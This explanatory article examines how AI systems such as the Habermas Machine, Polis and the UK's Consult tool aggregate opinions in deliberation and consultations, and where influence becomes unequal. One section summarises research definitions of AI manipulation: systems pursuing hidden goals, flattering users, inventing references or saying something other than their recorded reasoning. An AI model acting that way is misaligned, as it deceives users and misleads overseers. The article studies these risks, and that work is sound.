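# Unequal influence and changing opinions in AI-mediated deliberation and collective decision-making

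## How AI systems combine opinions and where influence becomes unequal

AI-mediated deliberation is discussion, consultation or voting in which software, usually a large language model, helps turn many people's views into one result. City councils, national governments, social networks and AI companies have all tried it. It draws on deliberative democracy, the political theory that a collective decision's legitimacy comes from the reasons people exchange beforehand as well as from the vote count. Exchanging reasons is slow and expensive to organise, and software could make it cheaper. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026) summarises a joint paper by the OECD and a German foundation on 50 cases in 22 countries. The cases cover nine kinds of use, including translation, moderation and sorting large volumes of comments.

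AI systems can play three roles that affect who can influence the result. A mediator takes in several people's views and proposes a text or decision for the group. A well-known example is the Habermas Machine, a language model that writes group statements. A scorer writes no contributions itself, but uses people's reactions to determine which contributions become prominent. Polis and Community Notes, for example, score statements by agreement across opposed groups. A delegate states views, ranks options or votes on behalf of one person. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system of delegates that deliberate while their users are absent. It argues for delegates because mediators and scorers still require people to read, write and come back, so human attention limits how much anyone can take part.

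### Influence and agenda power

A participant's influence is how much the collective result changes when someone changes or removes that participant's input. If n people give inputs x₁ to xₙ, and f is the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns those inputs into one result, then the influence of person i is the distance between f(x₁, …, xₙ) and the result when xᵢ is removed or replaced. In a two-way vote, that distance is zero or one. In a ranking, it might be the number of places an option moves. For a written statement, someone has to choose how to measure differences in meaning, and that choice affects the measured influence.

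A person's influence depends on what everyone else has said, so a fair estimate needs an average over many cases. Influence also differs from satisfaction, since someone whose opinion the whole group shares may be delighted with the final statement without having had any effect on it.

The aggregation rule can raise or lower one person's influence even when it applies the same formula to everyone's input. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) call the rule a transparent lever for deciding how much weight different perspectives get in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* They describe earlier work that compared rules ranging from a utilitarian one, which weighs all participants' preferences equally, to a Rawlsian one (after the philosopher John Rawls), which counts only the most dissenting participant's preferences.

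In a hypothetical example of the difference, five people score two drafts, A and B, from 0 to 10. Four mildly prefer A, giving it 6, 6, 7 and 6 and giving B 5, 5, 6 and 5. The fifth dislikes A and gives it 2, but gives B 5.

| Rule | All five answer honestly | The fifth person is absent | The fifth person gives A a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority preference | A wins, 4 to 1 | A wins, 4 to 0 | A wins, 4 to 1 |
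| Sum of scores | A wins, 27 to 26 | A wins, 25 to 21 | B wins, 26 to 25 |
| Highest minimum score | B wins, 5 to 2 | A wins, 6 to 5 | B wins, 5 to 0 |

The fifth person has no influence on the outcome under majority preference but decides it under the highest-minimum rule. Under the sum of scores, that person changes nothing by answering honestly but wins by exaggerating. Tessler and colleagues point out that a rule that weighs the strength of one person's preference against another's may reward people who overstate. Rankings remove this incentive to exaggerate, but they don't record that the fifth person minds much more than the other four.

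Whoever wrote drafts A and B in the example held agenda power, which is control over which questions, options or statements people get to judge. The removal test can't detect this power because it holds the options fixed. When an AI mediator writes the drafts, agenda power lies partly with the software and the people who configured it.

### From invitation to decision

The London Borough of Camden has documented a recent trial in enough detail for readers to trace a contribution from start to finish. Between September 2025 and March 2026, the council asked residents about adult social care, the support people need in old age, illness or disability. The trial was the first test of Waves, a model led by the think tank Demos. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) describes four phases, all online: a mass survey, a small panel, a second mass survey, and the panel again.

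The alternation responds to what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. In Tessler and colleagues' version, democracies want political equality (every voice or vote counts the same), inclusion (as many people as possible take part) and deliberation (people think the issue through), but these goals are hard to achieve together. Mass voting achieves equality and inclusion without deliberation. Online forums may achieve inclusion and deliberation, but unequal access and organised interests undermine equality. Deliberative Polls, Fishkin's own format, protect equality and deliberation but are hard to enlarge. Waves combines brief participation by many people with longer participation by a few.

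A resident who would want to stay in her own home can say so only if she hears of the survey and opens it. More than 1,200 people did so in the first phase, spending 11 minutes on average. Of these, 67% identified as women and 29% as men, although the council had targeted men in its outreach. Nearly 800 said they would do more, and from them a charity specialising in civic lotteries drew a panel of 50, broadly representative of the borough. Of the 50, 41 came and 30 returned for the final phase. A lottery of this kind can correct for age, sex or ethnicity, but not for whatever made people volunteer. The later dropouts also shifted the panel slightly towards home-owners and away from Asian and Black residents.

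Using AI may itself make people less willing to take part in deliberation and lower their expectations of its quality. For *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people, with quotas to match the adult population of Germany. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks in an online deliberation, such as summarising arguments or flagging disruptive behaviour, with three randomly assigned to AI and three to human moderators. The share willing to take part was 47.44% when humans did the task and 40.02% when AI did it. The share expecting good deliberation was 56.90% with humans and 47.53% with AI.

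The reluctance was stronger among respondents who saw large risks in AI, and weaker among those who saw benefits or who readily attributed human qualities to machines. General attitudes to technology made no difference. Of the 761 people who had rejected at least one AI-run session outright, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call the result a new deliberative divide that cuts across the familiar gaps of education and income. If people who distrust AI also think differently about the issue being discussed, their absence shifts the result before discussion begins. This is very probably the case for questions such as how to regulate AI.

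The survey's invitations were hypothetical, and respondents never saw such a system work. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments did, and they often preferred its statements to those of human mediators. The findings are compatible because the experiments included only people who had agreed to take part, so they could not measure how many others would have declined. The survey does not establish how many people would turn down a real invitation, or whether a better explanation of the AI's role would change their minds.

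In Camden, the resident's remark became one of 2,235 that the project team sorted into ten themes. Hers belongs under "Support to live at home and stay local". According to the companion impact report, Camden Council's *We Care* (2026), the panel placed that theme fourth and "Choice and control" first, though several discussion groups felt that staying local was part of choice and control. The panel later proposed 142 actions, which the project team condensed to 71 by removing repetition. A board of outside experts and council staff, chaired by the responsible Cabinet member, reviewed the content and structure of the engagement. This editorial work is ordinary and necessary, but it also gives the people who do it power over the agenda, because nobody can vote for a distinction that was lost when two ideas were merged.

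Scholars have studied inequality at the speaking stage for longer than at any other. In "Against Deliberation", Sanders (1997) opposed deliberation because she was concerned that forums which prize calm, reasoned argument favour people who already command attention, while others go unheard even when they talk. She proposed a politics with more room for testimony, in which people describe their own experience without having to turn it into a general argument.

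Christopher Karpowitz and Tali Mendelberg later measured part of the problem. *Democracy and Influence in Small Groups*, published by the SSRC, describes how they randomly assigned participants at two US sites to groups of five, varying the number of women and the decision rule. BYU News reported that in most of the groups, women spoke for less than 75% of the time that men did. The decision rule also mattered, according to figures in BuzzFeed's account. Under majority rule, each man in a group with one woman had nearly 9% more talking time than she did. With two women the gap was about 6%, and with four women and one man, each woman spoke about 2% more than he did. If those are percentages of the whole conversation, the lone woman had about 13% of it and each man about 22%.

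Under a unanimity rule, the talking-time gap facing a lone woman fell to a little under 3%. But in groups of four women and one man under the same rule, the man had 11% more talking time than each woman, so BYU News overstated the result when it described the inequality as having disappeared. A rule that lets one person block the decision seems to protect whoever is outnumbered, including men. The aggregation rule therefore affects who talks before the decision as well as how opinions are counted.

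In surveys of American jurors, gender was a poor predictor of how satisfied they were with their deliberations, but people can be content with a discussion in which they barely spoke.

When software collects written opinions in parallel, people don't have to compete for a turn to speak, but this doesn't help those who find writing difficult. Camden's panel talked aloud, partly on a platform called PSi, which runs small audio rooms without a facilitator and prompts participants who have not spoken. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* compares these sessions with ones led by a trained facilitator. Participants struggled at first, and some rooms were silent, but they improved with practice. Frequent reshuffling also helped because people carried ideas from one virtual table to the next. Hiding faces did not seem to be the reason people talked, and several participants said they would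 have liked to see each other. Starting with cameras on, before the audio rooms, helped them relate to one another.

Across the sessions, 83% to 93% of participants agreed that they had opportunities to share their views. If all 41 answered, between three and seven did not agree, and nudges are meant for these people. One participant described two others who "hardly said a word" and seemed nervous. Some found the unfacilitated talks, at 10 to 15 minutes, too long. Demos is still unsure whether deliberation can work without facilitators. Camden Council was more critical, saying that the self-managing format was "not fit for our purpose" and still needed manual facilitation. Zoom replaced it for the final phase.

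PSi also combined the votes, in a way that made influence depend partly on luck. Each small group saw only some of the ideas, and each round eliminated those with the fewest votes until four remained. With ten themes, a larger share of the panel reviewed each one. With 71 actions, the software shortened the discussions to 10 minutes and ran four rounds, so an idea's survival could depend on which people happened to see it early. Camden Council concluded that this ranking was premature and lacked rigour. The survey platform, Remesh, also has a feature that uses a model to predict how residents would vote on statements they have not seen, so some of a person's votes are guesses. The council set this feature aside because the provider had not resolved technical queries.

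The panel set its own consensus threshold of 73% for the final vote, and support for the five sets of expectations ranged from 83% to 97%. None of the 28 titles mentions staying at home, but the resident's wish to do so reappears in Camden Council's covering report to the Cabinet, also called *We Care* (2026), where officers cite it as matching the council's existing plans for care at home. The same report recommends that the Cabinet "notes" the expectations as a basis for a later strategy. The council was already taking most of the actions residents had suggested. A participant may therefore have had considerable influence on the document without affecting the service, and only a comparison of later decisions with earlier plans could show whether the service changed as a result.

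### Persuasion, manipulation and changes of mind

Deliberation is supposed to change opinions. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, talks in moderated small groups, questions competing experts, and then answers the questionnaire again. Fishkin treats the second set of answers as an estimate of what the public would think if it had the chance to consider the issue properly. On this view, a process that changed nobody's opinion would be a failure.

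The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the standard reason for worry, which is that groups of like-minded people tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. This is called group polarisation. Members hear mostly arguments for their own side, grow more confident as others agree, and adjust their stated views to stay in good standing. Defenders of Deliberative Polls answer that mixed groups, balanced materials and moderators counter these pressures. This reply is reasonable, but it implies that the design of the process determines where opinions go, so the designer influences opinions as well as options.

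In Camden, the aim of teaching residents about social care came with a risk of steering their opinions. By the end, 83% of the panel said their view of their own role in social care had changed a lot. In their covering report, the council's officers list more residents speaking up for social care and its proper funding as a marker of success. Nothing suggests that anyone deceived the panel, and teaching residents about care was an announced purpose of the project. But the body that commissioned the experts' briefings wanted opinion to move in a particular direction, and a change of mind is poor evidence of good deliberation when the organiser wanted it.

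Telling persuasion from manipulation requires knowing how a view changed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) says that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the listener examines it, whereas manipulation bypasses the listener's ability to reason. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that manipulated people do not fully understand what someone is doing to them, while rationally persuaded people authentically endorse their new belief. Based on both definitions, researchers could tell participants afterwards who was trying to change their opinion and how, then see whether they keep the new opinion.

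An auditor can also check, before anyone takes part, whether a system's goals are disclosed to its users. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) treats concealment as central to manipulation, in which a system works towards a hidden goal that users never agreed to. It lists exploiting emotional or cognitive weaknesses and tailoring messages to an individual as further signs, but doesn't require every sign in every case. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly distinguishes persuasion, which can work through reasons a person consciously evaluates, from manipulation, which often hides the influencer's intentions or uses emotion to bypass deliberate thought.

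The coding rules in *CogManip* (2026) check individual messages for invented data or references, appeals to authority in place of argument, refusal to acknowledge an error the user has pointed out, and flattery that serves a hidden goal. Several rules compare a model's recorded reasoning with what it tells the user, which is impossible with a human speaker.

None of this quite fits a mediator, because a group statement can be accurate in every sentence, flatter nobody, and still favour one side through what it leaves out. This bias may be unintentional, and definitions that require deliberate subversion would then exclude it. For collective decisions, it works better to define manipulation more widely, as changing the result or people's opinions by means that bypass or mislead their judgement, whether or not anyone planned it. This also covers false reports of one's own view, such as the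 zero that the fifth person gave draft A.

Experimenters can at least measure an AI system's influence by comparing people who use it with people who don't. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss a contested policy by text. Beforehand, members of some groups spent seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral and ask questions, others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. On a standard index of discussion quality, the chatbot groups then scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the groups whose members wrote alone. The same language model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, though the researchers checked its scores against another model's and against human assessments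 of 108 messages.

All participants stated their position on the policy three times: before and directly after a private session of seven minutes of reflection or video, and again after the group discussion. A much larger total shift in the chatbot groups than in the video groups would suggest that the chatbot had influenced people, although equal shifts could still be in different directions. Participants who had used the chatbot changed their minds after the private session, before they had met their group, while those in the other two conditions changed theirs after the group discussion. If the researchers had used questionnaires only at the start and the end, they would have attributed all of this change to the group. An earlier study of citizens' juries, which Li and colleagues cite, also found larger shifts while people were reading and reflecting than during formal discussion.

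## The Habermas Machine: a language model that writes a group's statement

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to write one statement that every member of a small, divided group could endorse. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented the system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in Science in October 2024. They collected the data between January and August 2023, using language models from 2022, so the results come from a system that is now several generations old.

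### From private opinions to a group statement

Each session had up to five participants, all adults in the UK, who never communicated directly with each other. Each person had five minutes to write an opinion in private on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The opinions averaged 65 words. Mediators call this approach a caucus, in which the mediator hears each party separately and then makes a proposal that all of them might accept.

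The machine consists of two language models. The first, with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), read all the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements. The team had trained it on group statements that earlier participants rated highly. In their 2026 essay on the system, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that they took no special steps to make the candidates diverse, beyond preventing exact duplicates. This gives the first model considerable agenda power.

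The second model is a reward model, which predicts how much a person would like a text. It took one participant's opinion, o, and one candidate statement, s, and produced a score, r(o, s). To train it, the team broke earlier participants' rankings down into pairs and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning scores into choices. It gives the probability that a person with opinion o prefers statement s to statement t as:

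P(s over t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(o, s) − r(o, t)))

Two candidates with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the probability to 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the choices people made. Ranking the 16 candidates by score then predicts a new participant's order of preference.

The machine then held a simulated election, using the predicted rankings as ballots and the Schulze method to count them. This method compares every pair of candidates by counting how many people rank each one above the other. A candidate that beats every rival wins. Sometimes no candidate does, because majority preferences can form a cycle. In a group of nine, for example, seven people might prefer A to B, six might prefer B to C, and five might prefer C to A. The method then looks at chains of victories and treats each chain as only as strong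 as its narrowest victory. A beats B and B beats C, which gives A a chain to C with a strength of six. C's direct victory over A has a strength of only five, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because A's direct victory over B has a strength of seven, while B's chain to A through C has a strength of five. A therefore wins.

The team wanted a rule that satisfied independence of clones, which prevents very similar candidates from splitting the vote. This matters when one model writes 16 drafts from the same few opinions. If people could name only their first choice, a popular compromise that appeared in six slightly different wordings might lose to an unpopular one that appeared once.

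In the main experiments, the machine repeated this procedure several times and showed participants the winning statement from each run. Participants rated and ranked these statements, and the Schulze method used their real rankings to pick one. Everyone then wrote a private critique of that statement. The machine used the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to produce revised statements, which participants also ranked. Each person then chose between the first winner and the winning revised statement. One question took about 15 minutes, and a group discussed three in an hour. Participants stated their position on each question before the first round and after the last, on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

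### How one wrong prediction can change the winner

Suppose a group of five has three candidate statements. Three people would rank them A, B, C, and the other two would rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, although two people rank it last. Now suppose the reward model wrongly predicts B, A, C for one of the three people who prefer A.

| Contest | Correct predictions | One wrong prediction |
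|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins, 3 to 2 | B wins, 3 to 2 |
| A against C | A wins, 3 to 2 | A wins, 3 to 2 |
| B against C | B wins, 5 to 0 | B wins, 5 to 0 |
| Overall winner | A | B |

The prediction error alone decided the outcome, since nobody changed their mind and the counting was correct both times. Errors about the two people who dislike A would have been harmless here because they already rank A last, so a wrong prediction could only help A. But a narrow majority prevails only if the model predicts every member's ranking correctly.

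The real vote that follows only partly protects against prediction errors. Participants can rank only the statements that won a simulated election, so they can't bring back one that those errors kept out.

Such errors make influence unequal if they affect some people more often than others. In their essay, Tessler and colleagues say that a fair reward model should be equally accurate for everyone, and warn that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English. They suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings, and asking a person for more detail when the model is unsure. The count could also use a range of possible rankings for each person instead of one best guess.

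### What one person's opinion adds

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) used an earlier version of the system to test what happens when a participant's opinion is left out. The study involved 3,211 people in 746 groups. For some statements, the system ignored one or two of a group's five opinions without telling the participants, and all five people then rated the result. Those whose opinions it had ignored agreed with the statement less, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale. Their ratings of its quality were only 0.10 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The statements apparently lacked something that mattered to these people but were not worse written.

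Half a point is a modest effect. In about half of the rounds, the whole group had been on the same side of the question from the start, so the remaining opinions would often have represented the excluded person's view. The test also measured the excluded person's agreement with the statement, not their influence on its text.

The 2022 system used a different aggregation rule. It treated the predicted agreement scores u₁ to uₙ as comparable between people and chose the statement with the highest welfare:

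W = [(1/n) × (u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α))]^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how heavily the rule penalizes inequality. When α is 0, W is the ordinary average, the utilitarian rule. As α grows, low scores count for more, and the formula approaches the Rawlsian rule. When α is 1, the formula becomes the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of the scores. In the earlier example of five people scoring two drafts, this moderate penalty is enough to change the winner from draft A to draft B when everyone scores honestly. Draft A has the higher ordinary average, 5.4 to 5.2, but draft B has the higher geometric mean, 5.2 to 5.0.

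Bakker and colleagues found that switching between aggregation rules did not reliably change either the average or the lowest rating in a group. They suggest that statements chosen by the utilitarian rule already took both majority and minority views into account. This weakens the claim that the choice of rule helps protect dissenters, at least in groups of four or five people who rate most candidate statements fairly well. Some kind of selection does seem to matter, though. When the team tested the later machine with different parts removed, they found that the simulated election contributed most to high endorsement.

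Bakker and colleagues couldn't establish exactly why people preferred the statements. They worried that participants might use the quality of an argument as a stand-in for agreement, which would give more influence to confident or authoritative people.

### Comparison with human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 participants in 75 groups of six. One randomly chosen member of each group acted as mediator, and received some training and a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from this person and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

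The machine's statements were somewhat longer than the human mediators' (about 126 words against 105), but people still agreed with them more after the team controlled for length. The mediators were not professionals, and neither they nor the machine received critiques to work from. The result shows that the machine did slightly better than motivated amateurs at writing a single draft. It also took seconds, while they took several minutes.

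A panel of 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. They were also less likely to think these statements expressed the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view, so the paper's summary goes further than these results when it lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages.

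The critique stage improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in total, people preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have done so only because it came later and they had put work into it. To check, the team had another 245 people write critiques and then compare statements generated with and without those critiques. They ranked the statements generated with the critiques higher, so the content of the critiques was affecting the text.

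### Changes of opinion

The machine also changed people's positions, although its developers had trained it only to write statements people would endorse. They measured the change with a group agreement index, which is the gap between the percentages of a group that agree and disagree with a proposal. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60.

The index rose by about eight points on average (8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 in the three sets of groups). One person switching sides usually moves the index for a group of five by 40 points, so the average rise equals about one switch for every five group discussions. The share of unanimous groups in the first set rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Participants reported that their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of rounds and had not changed in 60.3%. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they said the final group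 statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves. Many people may have adopted the machine's wording and reasons without feeling that they had changed sides.

Reading other people's views might have been enough to cause this movement. A control experiment with 372 people replaced the machine's statements with the group members' own opinions, which participants rated in the same way. Their agreement index fell by 0.5 points, a change well within chance. This is good evidence that reading a list of opinions raises agreement less than reading a statement that combines them. But the control groups wrote no critiques, so they also missed a chance to reconsider the question. Rating anonymous paragraphs is also very different from having a conversation, and the paper's summary overstates the comparison when it describes these participants as having directly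 exchanged views.

The experiments give little reason to attribute the convergence to artificial intelligence in particular. Tessler and colleagues found a similar convergence in an exploratory analysis of the rounds in which a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so a good compromise text may have this effect whoever writes it. The final survey came immediately after the discussions, so it didn't measure whether the new positions lasted.

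### Majority and minority opinions

To analyse minority influence, the team defined a minority opinion as one on the less popular side of the seven-point scale's neutral midpoint. About 77% of rounds in the three main sets began with people on both sides. To measure whose opinion the group statement reflected, the team used a language model that turns any text into 768 numbers, which serve as coordinates that place texts with similar meanings close together. For each question, they drew a line between the points for a plain statement in favour and a plain statement against, and scored each text by its position along that line. They then calculated how much weight the minority's scores needed to reproduce the group statement's score.

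In the first statements this weight was 0.29, equal to the minority's average share of the group. In the revised statements it rose to 0.36. If the majority's opinions are at +1 on the line and the minority's at −1, the first statement would be at 0.42 and the revised one at 0.28, closer to the minority but still on the majority's side. Tessler and colleagues think the first statement appeals mostly to the majority, which leads the minority to object and the machine to revise the statement toward the minority's view.

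Scores on the line explained only 41% of the variation in participants' own position ratings, so they capture the direction of an opinion far better than its substance. They also can't distinguish a minority within the winning side, such as the one person who supports a lower voting age for an unusual reason. A bland sentence midway between two camps might score as a perfect compromise even if it left out everything the minority had argued.

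Participants' opinions moved on average towards the majority, even though the text moved towards the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. Influence over a statement's wording is therefore a poor guide to influence over the group's opinions. Concessions may have made the majority's position easier for dissenters to accept, but the experiments did not test this.

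The team tested whether people moved toward the majority because they had seen more statements on that side. They found no significant relationship and concluded that the content of the statements must have caused the shift. But the test could have missed a small relationship, and the study didn't identify which parts of the content changed people's minds.

### A virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from a crowdsourcing website. For a more representative test, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for citizens' assemblies, selected 200 people to match the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023. Every group used the machine to discuss the same nine questions. Unlike members of an ordinary citizens' assembly, they did not hear expert evidence.

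The statements were about as popular as before, and agreement within groups rose again. Because the questions were the same for everyone, Tessler and colleagues could also see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
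| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Opinions on Brexit did not change. The analysis was exploratory, and only the shifts on prisons and asylum were statistically strong. With nine questions tested, one or two of the weaker results could easily be due to chance.

When separate groups all move in the same direction, good arguments or a shared slant in the software may be the cause. The team checked whether groups moved further towards a position when the machine's statements favoured it more than the group's own opinions did. They found no significant relationship, which is some evidence against a slant. But the check used the same scale from "for" to "against", so it would miss a model that stayed in the middle while presenting one side's reasons more attractively. Every group used the machine, so the assembly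 also can't show how opinions on asylum or prisons would have moved with a human mediator.

### Does the machine look more objective than it is?

The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg responded in a letter to Science in May 2025. According to MINT Research's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argued that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood how much depends on its designers' choices, such as the ranking method and the tuning of the model. Pearce's *What if everybody argued at the same time?* quotes their reason, which is that different voting procedures can produce very different results from the same inputs, and different model parameters would change which statements win.

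The five-person example supports them. Under a Borda count, a common rule that gives two points for a first place and one for a second, the correct rankings give A six points, B seven and C two, so B would win even with no prediction error. Someone who believed that the machine had simply found the group's view would not know that an equally respectable rule would have picked a different winner.

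In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues treat the explicit voting rule as an advantage over an ordinary chatbot, because people can inspect and replace it. They also recommend explaining the system clearly to participants. This answers the charge that the design is hidden, although the reward model's predictions remain much harder to inspect than the rule that counts them. But Tessler and colleagues are mainly concerned with people who distrust algorithms, and they propose building these people's confidence by demonstrating that the machine is effective. Cohen and Kugelberg worry about people having confidence without good reasons, which such demonstrations could make worse.

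The evidence on whether people see machines as neutral is mixed. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* compared conversations labelled as coming from an AI with ones labelled as coming from a human. People saw the AI-labelled partner as less neutral, by about half a standard deviation. Among those who saw the AI label, though, people who more readily assumed that machines are objective rated their partner as more neutral and changed their beliefs more. Cohen and Kugelberg's worry may thus apply to some participants but not to the average one. These were one-to-one conversations about health, so a proper test of the worry would show people the same group statement under both labels.

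### Does it count as deliberation?

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments wrote only to the machine, not to each other. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which assesses how democratic various systems are, credits the repeated rounds of critique with moving people past their first reactions but calls the process very controlled. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the philosophy of technology, goes further in *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the blog of the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, and denies that the process is deliberation. He thinks people come to understand each other's values through disagreement and emotional reactions, so a system that spares them this friction removes the most valuable part of deliberation. He also points out that the experiments measured agreement with statements but not whether participants came to trust or respect the people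 they disagreed with.

Replying in the 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues concede that trust, empathy and reciprocity are largely missing, but argue that privacy has benefits too, since people who don't face each other feel less pressure to say what is socially acceptable. They add that participants usually felt they had affected the outcome, almost never felt pushed towards a view, and often reported learning about other opinions. They say it is an open empirical question whether a policy needs personal trust between citizens to succeed, and that the answer may differ between a peace negotiation and the drafting of a document.

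These survey answers are encouraging, but they are about the process, not the other participants, so Sætra's point about respect still holds. No experiment in the paper compared the machine with a live discussion. People who need to agree on a text may lose little by using the machine, but there is no evidence yet that they would get along better afterwards.

### Is agreement the right goal?

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) examines the values built into the design and argues that it overemphasises agreement, confines participation to a private space, and reduces people to producing and rating opinions while the machine does the rest. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's criticism of the name. Volpe notes that Habermas saw consensus as a precondition of the right kind of discussion, not as its aim.

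Tessler and colleagues answer that the machine looks for common ground, which can be much less than agreement. A group may endorse a text that records agreement on one point and disagreement on another, and people may accept a statement because they think the process was fair. They also intend its texts as proposals for people to revise or reject, not as binding decisions. A system could work this way, but the one they tested chose statements by predicted approval, so it would report a disagreement only when doing so was likely to be popular. Tessler and colleagues also expect that seeking endorsement from larger groups could produce short, bland statements.

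Another criticism, which *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* attributes to Oleart and Palomo Hernández, is that treating democracy's problems as technical ones removes political conflict and bypasses the organisations that normally stand between citizens and the state. A trade union or a party can bargain, call a strike or campaign in elections, whereas 200 separate participants can only submit written opinions to the machine. The essay comes closest to this concern when it raises, but does not answer, the question of who should train and run such systems.

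The simulated election has also been criticized for giving each person an equal vote. In *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, a comment on the Science paper, Spang and Coeckelbergh object that some people have more to lose than others. Asylum is a clear case, since the people whom the policy affects most have no vote in a sample of UK residents. They note that designers could adjust the rule to give minorities more weight, but this would not solve the problem, because a small group may have much less at stake than a large one.

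### Larger groups and an alternative design

The published experiments used at most five opinions at a time. For a thousand residents, Tessler and colleagues propose working in stages. Each of 100 virtual tables of ten people would produce a statement, the machine would combine these statements in ten clusters of ten, and a last round would combine the results from the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the text at every stage, which would be difficult if a model read a thousand opinions at once.

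Working in stages could also make influence less equal. If the majority's view prevailed at every stage, a proposal could win with only 216 supporters out of 1,000, provided they sat in the right places. It would need six of the ten people at a table, at six of the ten tables in a cluster, in six of the ten clusters (6 × 6 × 6 = 216). The machine writes compromises, so the real effect should be weaker, but whoever assigns the seats would gain power over the result.

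The machine also relies on people writing what they think, and participants in the experiments had little reason not to. Tessler and colleagues doubt whether people would be as sincere if the political stakes were real. Other researchers have since used the public data from the experiments to study attacks.

In 2023, Fish and colleagues proposed a method that produces several statements instead of one, and Tessler and colleagues cite it among the work that inspired them. According to *Habermolt*, the method chooses a set of statements that proportionally represents people's free-form opinions. A sizeable minority could then have its own statement instead of relying on concessions in someone else's.

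## Language-model summaries of large public consultations

The Habermas Machine processes about five opinions at a time, but a government consultation can attract tens of thousands of free-text answers. Officials usually condense them by listing themes and counting how many answers mention each one. This work can take a team weeks, and language models now do much of it.

### From answers to themes

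The UK government has built a tool called Consult to analyse responses to public consultations. The tool extracts topics from the responses and presents them to policymakers on dashboards, according to its public transparency record, DSIT's *Consult*. A language model first reads the answers to a question and proposes a long list of themes. The officials running the consultation choose which themes to use, and can edit them or add their own. The model then labels every answer with one or more of the chosen themes.

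Agenda power in this process lies with the officials and the model that drafted their list of themes. An answer that fits none of the chosen themes stays in the files but does not appear in the dashboard's counts.

*Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, a government announcement, reports that Consult sorted tens of thousands of responses to one independent review in about two hours at a cost of £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. These rates can't be compared directly, because a tool that copied the first group's every decision would agree with "one or both" 100% of the time. The experts' low agreement is more informative, because it suggests that sorting opinions often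 has no single correct answer to test a model against.

In an evaluation on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, Consult scored 0.76 out of 1 on the F1 measure, which penalises both wrong and missing labels. According to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, reviewers left the labels unchanged for 60% of responses, and their corrections to the rest had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes. But a stable ranking is poor evidence that a tool detects rare views. If 4,000 answers mention cost and 12 mention a danger nobody else noticed, a tool could miss all 12 without changing the order of the main themes.

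The UK's Department for Transport (DfT) has used a similar tool on 200,000 responses and estimates that it cuts the cost of analysis by 50% to 70%. *Consult* (2026), a notice inviting government teams to join a waitlist, says a full rollout across government should follow in 2027.

Written summaries have even less room for rare views than a list of themes does. If a 500-word summary of 1,000 answers divided its space in proportion, a view that five people hold would get two or three words. The length and repetition of answers matter too. *Who Speaks Matters* (2026), which describes a system for searching Italian parliamentary debates, warns that language models tend to over-represent the most vocal speakers because those speakers supply most of the text. A campaign group that submits many long answers to a consultation might gain influence in the same way.

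### The DeliberationBank study

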